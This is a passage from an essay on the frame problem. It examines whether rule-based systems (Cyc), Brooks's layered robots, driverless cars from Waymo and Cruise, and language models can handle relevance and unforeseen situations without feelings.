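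*Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* (Crease, 2019) explains the point with a bet on a racehorse. A programmer might list the horse's age, its past wins and the jockey's record. Dreyfus would add that the horse's allergies or the jockey's mood may matter in a particular race. The programmer can write a second frame that brings in these factors when they are relevant, but then something has to determine when to apply it.

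Microtheories face the same challenge, since the program has to find the right one among thousands. In practice, a person often chooses it. Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran, who studied a research version of Cyc in 2010, reported that a trained specialist could easily need several minutes to do this. Cyc also has rules about contexts, such as rules for working out where a conclusion holds if its premises come from two microtheories, but Dreyfus could ask what selects those rules.

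But the microtheories form a hierarchy, and a designer can put rules for choosing a context in the most general one, at the top, where they always apply and nothing has to select them. A program could run one test for each of the 10,000 microtheories on every situation it meets, which would take a computer very little time if the tests were simple. The regress argument therefore does not show that a program made of rules must go on forever.

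Making the program stop at the right place is much harder. Suppose the daughter takes her first step towards the top of an open staircase. All six rules still apply, so the program concludes that her parent is smiling. To prevent this, someone must have written a rule about small children and stairs, and the description of the situation must mention the staircase. The description in the original example contains only a parent, a daughter and a first walk, so whoever wrote it had dealt with the wide frame problem before the program started.

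Lenat and Marcus accept that a description has to leave things out. They write that one could state endless facts about a car accident, and that the position of each blade of grass is not worth stating. That is usually true, but an investigator might use a strip of flattened grass to work out where the car left the road.

### A recogniser without rules

Another way to stop the regress is to deny that recognising a situation requires a frame. A smoke alarm responds to smoke without using a description of typical fires. A more flexible system, trained on thousands of labelled photographs, can classify a new one as a birthday party. Its output can then select the birthday frame, and no further frame has to select the classifier.

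Dreyfus himself describes something similar in people, drawing on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. As people gain experience, they distinguish situations more and more finely, without storing what they learn as represented facts. If a response turns out badly, they refine the distinction. For example, the streets look different to someone who has learned their way around a city, so they don't consult a list of landmarks.

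Dreyfus meant this as an account of creatures with bodies and needs, and he criticized Rodney Brooks's robots, which had no central model of the world, for responding only to fixed features of it. Still, many learning programs could fairly be described as responding, checking the result and refining the distinction. A defender of feeling might reply that a person feels it when something "turns out badly". But a designer can give a program a score to improve, and showing that a score could never serve the same purpose would take a separate argument.

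A learned recogniser can also be wrong, like the classifier that labelled an ambulance as a mushroom. The reply to Dreyfus removes the regress, but it doesn't guarantee that the program will detect the staircase. Lenat and Marcus suggested combining Cyc with language models, which learn from text, and using the models to translate English into CycL. When they asked GPT-3, an early model, to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, it produced a formula that wrongly represented the date as touching the object.

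### What Cyc adds to the coverage argument

Cyc can draw far more conclusions than it has assertions, much as eight rules covered every situation in Dennett's room. Lenat and Marcus estimate that trillions of trillions of conclusions are within a few reasoning steps. This again counts against the argument that rules can't cover every situation simply because there are too many situations.

But Cyc does support a more practical claim, that writing common sense by hand is slow and leaves gaps. After 2,000 person-years of work, its founder and his co-author judged that its knowledge was "often not deep and broad enough". This is good evidence for the claim, though it does not prove that no larger effort could succeed. The gaps would probably matter more for a robot in a kitchen, because Cyc mostly answers questions people ask it, while the robot would first have to describe its own situation.

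Nothing in Cyc's history supports the further claim that feeling would fill those gaps. The shortcomings Lenat and Marcus list are in breadth, speed and understanding English. Even if Cyc could feel a parent's alarm, something would still have to detect the staircase and connect it with falling before the alarm could start. Feeling may well help people notice such things, but Cyc is poor evidence about whether a system without feeling could learn to notice them, because people wrote most of Cyc's knowledge by hand.

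## Rodney Brooks's robots: behaviour without a central model

Cyc can reason only about situations that someone has described to it. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began building robots that needed almost no description of their surroundings. Most mobile robots of the time turned sensor readings into a model of the world, used it to make a plan, and then carried out the plan. Gat (1998) points out in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that planning was slow, and the world could change before the robot had finished. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) proposed dividing the control program by behaviour instead. One complete program would keep the robot from hitting things, and others layered on top would make the robot wander and explore.

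### Three layers on one robot

Brooks's first robot, Allen, was about 43 centimetres across and had a ring of twelve sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing echoes.

Allen's lowest layer avoids obstacles. It treats each echo as a push away from whatever returned it, and the push weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose a box is one metre to Allen's left and a wall is two metres to its right. If the box pushes with a strength of 1, the wall pushes with a strength of 1/4, so Allen moves to the right. A separate reflex stops Allen if it is rolling forward and something is directly ahead. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, and then scurried away.

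The second layer makes Allen wander. It picks a random direction every ten seconds or so, adds a push away from any obstacles, and sends the result to the motors in place of the lowest layer's command. The third layer makes Allen explore. It looks for a distant place that seems reachable and replaces the random direction with the direction to that place.

Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture because a higher layer can take over, or subsume, the role of a lower one. Each layer consists of small modules that send one another messages. A higher layer can replace a message on its way into a module, which Brooks calls suppression, or block a message on its way out, which he calls inhibition. In the version he describes in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks 1990), both effects wear off after two ticks of a clock that ticks every 0.04 seconds on most of the robots. A higher layer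 therefore has to keep sending messages to stay in control, and if it stops, the lower layer takes over again within a tenth of a second.

Nothing in Allen's program represents a person, but Allen can still avoid one who steps into its path as it heads for the far end of a room. The third layer keeps sending the same direction, and the second layer adds a push away from the person, so Allen steers around them. If the person steps right in front of it, the reflex in the lowest layer stops the wheels, because no higher layer overrides that reflex. The third layer also measures how far the wheels have turned, so it can correct the course after a detour.

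### Sensing again instead of updating

To infer that a doorway is still clear after the robot has rolled forward a metre, a program of the kind McCarthy and Hayes had in mind would need a frame axiom stating that rolling forward does not block doorways. Brooks's robot Allen just takes another sonar reading. It stores no fact about the doorway, so it needs no rule for carrying that fact over from one moment to the next. Brooks's slogan was that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and leaves nothing out.

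The program does not have to select a rule either, so it avoids Dreyfus's regress of frames. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review, quotes a passage in which Brooks writes that there are "no choices to be made" and that the state of the world largely determines what the robot does.

This works only where a robot can manage without stored facts. Gat gives an example where a stored fact would help. When sonar hits a wall at an angle, it can bounce away without returning a useful echo, so the wall seems to vanish. A robot that had recorded the wall there a moment earlier could avoid driving into it. Even Allen's third layer kept one running record, of the distance travelled, which became inaccurate when the wheels slipped.

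Sensing again also reveals an effect only after it has happened. If R1 had worked like Allen and had a bomb detector, it could have registered that the bomb was following it out of the room and let go of the wagon. That would have been an improvement, but the method doesn't help with actions the robot cannot undo, such as dropping a vase. Someone would also have had to anticipate bombs to fit the detector in the first place.

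### From the laboratory to the living room

Allen ran for several hours in a cluttered laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although Brooks admits that the people around it were careful to move slowly. Sometimes a sonar error made Allen aim for a spot behind a wall, and it stopped where the pull of the goal balanced the push of the wall. A module that checked only whether the robot was idle would then start a search for a new goal, so Allen could recover without any representation of what had gone wrong.

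A later robot, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans. Its modules did not send messages to one another. The can finder lined the robot up with a can, the arm began to reach when its module detected that the wheels had stopped, and the fingers closed when anything broke an infrared beam between them. Herbert could therefore take a can that a person handed to it without needing a separate rule for doing so.

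The smallest of the robots, Squirt, weighed about 50 grams. It hid in dark corners, waited for a noise followed by a few minutes of silence, and then moved towards the source of the noise. An onlooker might have called it timid and curious. Its whole control program took up 1,300 bytes, less than a page of text.

iRobot, which Brooks co-founded in 1990, launched the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner in 2002. Early Roombas had no map of the house. They combined simple behaviours such as spiralling, following walls and turning away after a bump, which was enough to clean most floors fairly well. But owners reported that Roombas spread dog mess through the house when they ran into it, because their program did not distinguish it from ordinary dirt. In 2021 iRobot released a model with a camera and software trained to recognise the mess and steer around it. This is the pattern Dennett described, in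 which designers add a provision for each case that goes wrong.

### Where the layers stopped scaling

Brooks listed combining more than about a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem, and he wrote in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* that researchers had no tools for predicting which behaviours would conflict. The number of pairs that might conflict rises from 66 with a dozen behaviours to 276 with two dozen. In Gat's view, the robot Herbert marked the limit of the approach. No record showed it completing the whole task flawlessly, and as of 1998 no other robot built purely on subsumption had matched its abilities.

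Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who had tried the method. Higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could require redesigning the whole controller. Hartley also found that two nearly identical scenes could mean different things in different contexts. For example, a can on a desk in an empty office is rubbish, but during a meeting it is probably someone's drink. A designer could add a layer that stops Herbert from taking cans while people are present, but then Herbert would also leave the rubbish whenever a cleaner was in the room. Each layer still suits only the situations its designer had in mind.

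Some later robots kept the layers but changed how they interacted. Tooth, completed in 1989, searched for foam cups and carried them back to a light bulb. Its higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of replacing their results. It ran dozens of trials without failing, though its task was easier than Herbert's. Giving it a different task required rewriting the program.

By 1998 a common solution had three components. One reacted quickly and stored as little as possible, another used a memory of recent events to choose the next behaviour, and a slow planner made predictions. The first is close to Brooks's original idea. The other two brought back stored descriptions and the risk that these would go out of date.

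### Within a context and between contexts

The philosopher Michael Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, splits the wide frame problem into two problems. The first is acting on what is relevant within a context, and the second is adapting to a new context when nobody can list all possible contexts in advance. Herbert dealt with the first when it found a can on a cluttered desk. It would have faced the second if a meeting had begun.

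Wheeler answers the first problem with special-purpose couplings, which are direct links between sensing and movement that serve a single task. He takes an example from Barbara Webb, who built a robot to model how a female cricket finds a mate. The cricket's eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer to a singing male, and she moves towards that side. The nerve cells between her ears and her legs are tuned to the rhythm of her own species' song, so other sounds do not trigger this movement. Unlike R2D1, which had to derive each irrelevant fact before labelling it irrelevant, the cricket does not have to classify irrelevant sounds. This is a good answer to R2D1's difficulty, but it depends on evolution or an engineer having already settled which sound matters.

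Wheeler accepts that a collection of such couplings would not explain how an agent copes with new contexts. To explain this, he proposes continuous reciprocal causation, in which many parts of a system influence one another at the same time. Each part's job then depends on the others and may change radically, whereas Allen's obstacle module always does the same job.

His main example is the GasNet, a simulated neural network. Its units send signals along connections, as in other networks, but can also release a simulated gas that spreads and changes how nearby units respond. This lets the network reorganise itself without anyone rewiring it. Researchers have used simulated evolution to design GasNets that control robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks.

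Wheeler calls the evidence "far from decisive", and even that seems generous. We can infer little about open-ended adaptation from simple tasks of this kind, and a network that reorganises itself easily could do so in an unhelpful way. Wheeler says that selection or learning would have to tune it, but it is unclear how well the tuning would carry over to unfamiliar situations, as with any learned abstraction.

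### Are representations to blame?

Dreyfus considers Brooks's approach an important advance, but he thinks the robots "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem because they can respond only to a small, fixed set of features. He wants AI to follow the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who denied that people first register neutral facts and then work out what they mean. When a classroom gets too warm, the people in it are drawn to open the windows without first considering the chalk dust.

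Dreyfus thinks brains manage this without internal representations, and he cites the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on smell in rabbits. In Freeman's model, when a rabbit sniffs a carrot, activity across its whole olfactory bulb settles into a pattern shaped by past experience. The pattern reflects what the carrot means to the rabbit, for example that it is something to eat. Learning a new smell slightly changes all the other patterns.

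Wheeler agrees that such brain dynamics are important, but he also allows a limited kind of representation. He describes a robot by Franceschini and colleagues that steers towards a light using a temporary map of obstacles. The map records which directions to avoid, relative to the robot, but not the shapes of the obstacles. Dreyfus objects that a machine with any representations must still determine which of them are relevant. Wheeler replies that this robot never has to, because its map is part of a mechanism that uses it for only one purpose.

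Wheeler is right about this robot. But a household robot might have thousands of maps and many uses for them, and would have to choose among them. For that case, Wheeler relies on continuous reciprocal causation, but he has little evidence for it, so Dreyfus's objection is harder to dismiss.

In *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, the philosopher Nancy Salay argues that Dreyfus misidentifies the cause of the frame problem. She traces it to systems that give things a fixed meaning and then have to work out whether it applies. A red light means stop, for example, but not if a police officer is waving drivers through after an accident. This counts against systems whose meanings do not arise from their own dealings with the world. To justify rejecting representations altogether, Dreyfus would need to show that they cannot arise from such dealings, and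 Salay finds no argument for this in his work. Even if thinking grows out of skills that involve no representations, it may still use them. She compares thinking to dancing, which grows out of movement and can follow music even though movement in general does not.

Salay's criticism seems correct, and it fits the history of robotics, in which engineers found it useful to put memory and planning back. Her own proposal is less convincing. She suggests that the frame problem cannot be formulated for a properly embodied system, because such a system responds continuously and never has to decide what is relevant. But Herbert did not decide what was relevant either, and it could still have made the mistake of taking someone's drink.

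### What the robots managed without feeling

We can explain what these robots did without assuming that they felt anything. A light sensor, two microphones and a short program account for Squirt's hiding, even though it looks like fear. The robots therefore support the engineering claim for a modest kind of autonomy, in which a machine runs unsupervised for hours in rooms that were not built for it. Brooks also mentions a six-legged robot that learned to walk from negative feedback when it fell, and there is no reason to think that falling hurt.

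Someone who thinks robots need phenomenal states can fairly object that these robots coped only with the kinds of situation their designers had in mind, but this doesn't show that feeling would have helped in other situations. Gat describes conflicts between layers, missing memory and an inability to take on new tasks, and engineers made progress on all of these faults by changing the software.

Dreyfus comes closest to giving a reason why robots would need phenomenal states. He argues that a machine could learn to act intelligently in the human world only if its program included a model of a body like ours, with our needs, pleasures and pains, and he thinks nobody has a chance of building such a model. However, a model of pain might only register damage and change the robot's priorities, and Dreyfus gives no argument that the robot would also have to feel pain.

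## Driverless cars and road situations nobody planned for

Brooks's robots worked in rooms where their designers could guess most of what might happen. Driverless taxis are a good test of the coverage argument because they work on public streets, where designers can guess much less. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the leading American operator and offers driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas.

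### From sensors to steering

Driverless cars usually divide the work into perception, prediction and planning. Suppose the car is approaching a cyclist from behind, and a delivery van is blocking the lane ahead of her. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a label, a position and a speed. Prediction estimates what each object will do next. It might give a 70% chance that the cyclist will swing out around the van and a 30% chance that she will stop behind it. Planning compares possible paths for the car and picks one. Here it would probably slow the car down to leave her room.

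Programmers once wrote by hand much of what driverless cars use for perception, prediction and planning. In perception, neural networks trained on labelled sensor recordings have largely replaced hand-written descriptions of objects such as cyclists, and prediction now relies heavily on networks trained on recorded traffic. Planning still uses more hand-written rules, partly because traffic law already consists of rules. Some planners also learn from human driving, and some developers train a single network to go from camera images to steering, often with hand-written safety checks around it.

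The rules that remain depend on the learned parts. A rule about giving cyclists room applies only if the perception system has labelled something as a cyclist, so a car with that rule can still pass a cyclist too closely.

### One odd situation every 10,000 miles

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation, such as a horse on the road or a mattress falling off a lorry, and a car meets each kind once every 10 million miles on average. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet a horse on the road about once in 1,000 years, but would meet some odd situation about once a year, because together the 1,000 kinds occur about once every 10,000 miles.

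A fleet meets unusual situations far more often than a single car does. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, which would mean about 400 unusual situations a week. If engineers had dealt with 900 of the 1,000 kinds, the fleet would still meet about 40 a week that they had not dealt with.

On these figures, though, the engineers would soon have examples of every kind of odd situation. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, enough to meet each kind about 27 times. If there were instead a million kinds, each occurring once in 10 billion miles, a single car would meet odd situations just as often, but the engineers would still have no examples of most kinds.

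| | 1,000 kinds, each once in 10 million miles | 1,000,000 kinds, each once in 10 billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between odd situations | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| Odd situations in 271.3 million miles | about 27,000 | about 27,000 |
| Average number of times the fleet has met each kind | 27 | 0.027 |
| Share of kinds the fleet has never met | almost none | about 97% |

Nobody knows which column is closer to real roads, and the answer depends partly on the software. A mattress, a ladder and a sofa are three kinds of situation if each needs its own response, but only one if the program treats them all as "large object in the lane". People seem to rely on such abstraction, because most drivers would slow down for a horse the first time they met one while driving. But they would also have learned about horses elsewhere, and a program trained only on driving lacks that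 background.

### Pulling over with a pedestrian underneath

A broad category can also lead a car to the wrong response. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, knocking her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then classified the crash as a side-impact collision and began to pull over. The car dragged the woman, who was still under it, 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

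Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a minor side collision because it gets the car out of traffic. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash for General Motors and found three technical errors (Carrier Management, 2024). The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. These errors led the car to drive on instead of making an emergency stop.

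The designers had provided a suitable response, but the software selected a different one, so the failure is closer to the wide frame problem than to a missing rule. The car moved without taking account of what would move with it, like Dennett's R1, which pulled out the wagon with the bomb on it.

A human driver who saw the woman fall in front of the car would probably be horrified and stay put, but the driver would first have to notice the fall and remember that she had not reappeared. A program could do the same by recording her last known position and assuming she was still there until a sensor showed otherwise. The human driver who first hit her presumably had normal feelings, yet Humanoid Liability's *Cruise Robotaxi Shutdown* describes that collision as a hit-and-run.

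The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise had dealt with regulators. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, at meetings the day after the crash its staff played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud. By January 2024, according to Michigan Public (2024), the company had paused its driverless service everywhere and its chief executive had resigned. It also cut about a quarter of its workforce, and the robotaxi operation eventually shut down.

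### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's engineers had planned for this by programming the cars to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, as the law requires of people. Yet many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, adding to the traffic jams.

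Waymo explained why its robotaxis got stuck during the San Francisco blackout in a statement that appears in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the software sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that its choice is the safest. These requests go to Waymo's fleet response team (O'Kane, *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout*, 2025). So many arrived at once that some cars had to wait for a reply.

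A backlog of requests can build up quickly. Suppose ten people can each answer 120 requests an hour, or 1,200 in total. On an ordinary day, cars send 300 requests an hour, and none waits long. If a blackout raises this to 2,400 an hour, the backlog grows by 1,200 every hour. A car that sends a request at the end of the first hour waits another hour for an answer.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that engineers generally program such cars to stop when uncertain. That rule usually works well for one car but badly when a whole fleet follows it at once. The average of one odd situation every 10,000 miles has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show how those situations cluster. A blackout can cause thousands of them in an afternoon, and it can combine them. For example, police officers directed traffic by hand at some of the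 dark junctions, where taking turns would be wrong.

Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Waymo later began a fleet-wide update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. The company said this would help them cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively".

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now require some proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. This seems reasonable, because an earthquake could put out the traffic lights, damage the roads and cut the connection to the people who answer the cars' requests, and an update about power cuts would address only the traffic lights.

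### Construction zones, floods and a hidden police officer

Some of Waymo's most persistent trouble has been with roadworks, which are more common than horses or earthquakes. In April and May 2026, the company recorded 13 cases of its cars entering freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs, and near San Francisco, they drove between the cones.

The recall report from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first is a perception failure and the second is a planning failure. A better detector would not fix the planning failure, because the planner would still give the cones lower priority than other hazards.

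In June, Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow down if the car might be in one. The company then resumed freeway rides. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), its cars drove into closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company issued another update on 6 November, and that within days three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

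California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The state also cited a car that had tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city that had them and was still working on a remedy in late November.

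The failures in construction zones are better evidence for the coverage argument than failures in exotic situations would be, because the engineers knew about construction zones, had months to work on them, and still did not cover them all. Construction zones, like Miracchi's dinner invitations, probably come in too many forms for a fixed pattern to capture. However, the failures show only that these versions of the software had not learned the category well enough. People recognise most construction zones easily, perhaps because of what they know about cones, workers and diggers.

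A driverless car can recognise a hazard and still fail to avoid it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected that the water might be impassable, slowed the car, and drove on. The software had the information it needed but gave it too little weight. Someone who thinks robots need feelings could argue that the purpose of fear is to give such information enough weight, but an engineer can change the weighting without making the car afraid, and fear does not reliably keep people out of floodwater either.

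Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This may well be the safest choice, but it limits the situations the car faces, as the designer of a microworld does, instead of making the software better at handling them. The ban on freeway driving has the same effect.

A recall in November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. The car apparently then stopped obeying. A person would assume that an instruction to stop still holds while a bus passes in front of the officer. This is the logicians' assumption that a fact persists unless something changes it. The case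 shows the limits of Brooks's method of sensing the world again, because the car needed to store the instruction while the officer was hidden. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November.

### Crashes per million miles

This doesn't mean the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo publishes a comparison of the two that covers its 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

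| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, whereas human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

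Waymo's figures come from crash reports that federal rules require. For human drivers, the researchers divided passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drove in the same areas. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human figure for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that people do not report to the police. The comparison is Waymo's own, but its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed papers, and outsiders can check it against public data.

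The comparison still has gaps. The human figures leave out freeways, where Waymo has had so much trouble, and the researchers could not adjust for the time of day. The human drivers also include people who were drunk, tired or driving old cars, so Waymo's advantage over a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be smaller. Even so, these gaps can't easily explain a 95% reduction, and there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on city streets.

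Crash rates are weaker evidence about how driverless cars handle unforeseen situations. Suppose human drivers have 95 crashes in ordinary situations and 5 in unforeseen ones, while driverless cars cover the same distance with 5 crashes in ordinary situations and 13 in unforeseen ones. The driverless cars have 82% fewer crashes in total, but more than twice as many in unforeseen situations. This could happen because they avoid the ordinary crashes that drunk or distracted drivers cause. Crash rates also leave out cars that block a dark junction or enter a closed lane without hitting anything.

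Still, the figures strongly support the engineering claim. A machine that very few people think can feel has driven hundreds of millions of miles on streets its designers did not control, with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause. Anyone who thinks driving in an open world requires phenomenal states has to explain how it did this.

### The people who answer the requests

Human help is part of the explanation. Waymo counts its miles as driverless because nobody is at the wheel, but the cars can still send a person a request for help, as they did during the blackout. The company also increased its use of remote assistance as part of the June remedy for construction zones. The crash figures therefore do not show how well the software would do without human help.

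This supports the coverage argument, since Waymo still relies on people for some situations that its software does not handle with enough confidence. But it does not show that feelings are what enable people to handle them. Someone looking at camera images of a dark junction may feel bored or anxious, but also knows how junctions work, can reason about what the other drivers are doing, and can report the answer. This knowledge and these abilities are matters of access consciousness. Crediting the feelings with the result would repeat the mistake Block found in Searle's argument about seizures.

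The blackout gives a little evidence against crediting the human helpers' phenomenal states. Waymo responded by giving its software more information about power cuts, so that it would depend less on human confirmation. If that works, information can replace at least some of what the people contributed. However, many of the requests may have been easy, with the person only approving what the software had already chosen.

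We could learn more from requests where the person overrules the software. If another program, such as one of the general-purpose models that now control some robots, were given the same images and reached the same answers as the person, feeling would not be necessary for that part of the job. If it did worse, the cause might be a lack of feeling, but it could equally be a lack of knowledge about roads.

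## Language models and the robots they control

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. It learns from billions of documents which earlier words help to predict later ones, without being given a list of facts like Cyc's or rules about which facts matter for which task. Networks of the same kind now control robots, so they are a good test of whether a machine can learn what is relevant without being told.

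### How attention weights words

Most language models are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017. Its central operation is attention, which lets a model use some words more than others when it processes a text. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The query of one word and the key of another determine how strongly the two are connected, and the value is the information that passes between them. The formula is:

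Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values for all the words, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ compares each query with each key by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Dividing by √d keeps these scores from growing too large. Softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output for each word is the average of the values under these weights.

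In the sentence "The robot passed the blue walls and a bomb, reached the wagon and pulled it," suppose the query for "it" is (2, 0, 2, 0) and we consider only three of the earlier words. Each key has four entries, so the formula divides by 2.

| Word | Key | Match with the query | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wagon | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 70.5% |
| bomb | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.4 | 25.9% |
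| walls | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.5% |

If the value for "wagon" is (10, 0), the value for "bomb" is (0, 10) and the value for "walls" is (0, 0), the output is about (7.1, 2.6). The network now represents "it" mostly as the wagon, slightly as the bomb and hardly at all as the walls. A real model uses much longer lists and repeats the calculation in many successive layers.

I made up these numbers, but a real model learns its own. They start out random, so "it" might draw on the walls as much as on the wagon. Each time the model predicts a word, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely.

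### What the weights do not show

A weight of 70.5% shows how much "wagon" contributes to one calculation, but not that the wagon is what matters. With different learned numbers, the same formula would give most of the weight to the walls. Training favours whatever helped to predict text, which is often, but not always, what matters for a task.

Attention also examines irrelevant things. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words to compare, and softmax gives even the least useful word a weight above zero. This resembles R2D1, which had to derive every implication before ignoring it. However, attention can examine everything because a text is finite and a computer chip can compare all its words in a fraction of a second, whereas R2D1's list of implications was endless.

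Somebody or something has to put the relevant facts into the text. If a description of the daughter's first step leaves out the staircase, the model can't give any weight to the word "staircase". It may have learned that toddlers fall down stairs, but nothing in the description prompts it to apply this. Researchers therefore have to test a model's behaviour to find out how well it identifies what is relevant.

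### Ten facts about a city

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) asked each model to act as a city guide for a visitor who wanted to go to the library. The model received ten facts, including that children were playing in a square, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, a shopping mall was giving away ice cream, and trains were running late. The task was to identify which facts affected the route and which the model could ignore, and to recommend a route.

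The prompt then added that the path near the café was closed and the visitor wanted to take a train to a museum after the library. The train delays had not mattered for getting to the library, but now they did. This is a sensible test of the wide frame problem because what is relevant changes with the task.

Oka gave the task to 13 models, one of them a compressed version of another, and ran five trials with each. ChatGPT-4o marked the answers out of 60, with up to 10 points for each of six criteria, including the selection of relevant information, adaptability and clarity.

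| Model | Average score out of 60 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
| Phi-3 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 |
| Phi-3, compressed | 19.0 |
| Six other small models | 0 to 10 |

The gap between the large and small models is probably real, since several of the small ones often produced no answer. The exact scores are less trustworthy because ChatGPT-4o graded its own answers, ranking itself second, and no person checked its grading. Oka also reports that Phi-3 and its compressed version gave superficially identical answers, yet their scores differ by nine points.

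The prompt also contains no map. Nobody can tell whether the unsafe building is on the way to the library, so there is no correct route to compare the answers with. An answer may score highly partly because it sounds sensible.

Another weakness of tests based on famous puzzles is that the puzzles may be in the training data. A model trained on discussions of Dennett's robots could explain what R1 should have done even if it couldn't find a side effect on its own. Oka's city is a new scenario, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because texts about roadworks and late trains are common.

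Even a perfect score would not show that a model had solved the wide frame problem. Oka chose the ten facts, and the model is told in the prompt that it can ignore some of them. A robot in the city would have to find those ten facts among everything its cameras recorded.

### Small kiwis and forgotten blocks

A harder test is to add an irrelevant fact without warning. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190 whatever their size, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Adding such remarks reduced the models' accuracy by up to 65%.

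The mistake is easy to understand if the models had learned from school problems, where almost every number is needed. The pattern they had learned usually identifies what is relevant, but it failed when the problem was unusual. These models are two years old, however, and newer ones are so much better at mathematics that the result is a poor guide to how they would perform.

Language models can also make mistakes about what an action leaves unchanged. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) studied this with problems about stacked blocks, deliveries and similar small worlds, some involving as many as 19 actions. It found that after an action, a model would sometimes change the state of an unrelated object. This is the narrow frame problem in a new form. STRIPS can't make this mistake because it keeps every fact that is not on an action's list, whereas a language model has to learn that most things stay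 the same.

The models also made errors that match the ramification and qualification problems. For example, if someone takes the top block off another and puts it on the table, neither block has anything on it, but a model might record this only for the block that moved. Models also invented preconditions that were not in the problem, and then concluded that a possible action was impossible.

Wu and Liu's remedy, ProRAC, has the model work through one action at a time. The model extracts the starting state from the text, updates it in a separate request after each action, and answers the question from the last state in a final request. Each update request includes a human-written description of what the actions do. ProRAC raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 45.5% to 91.3% on questions about the effects of actions in one of the small worlds.

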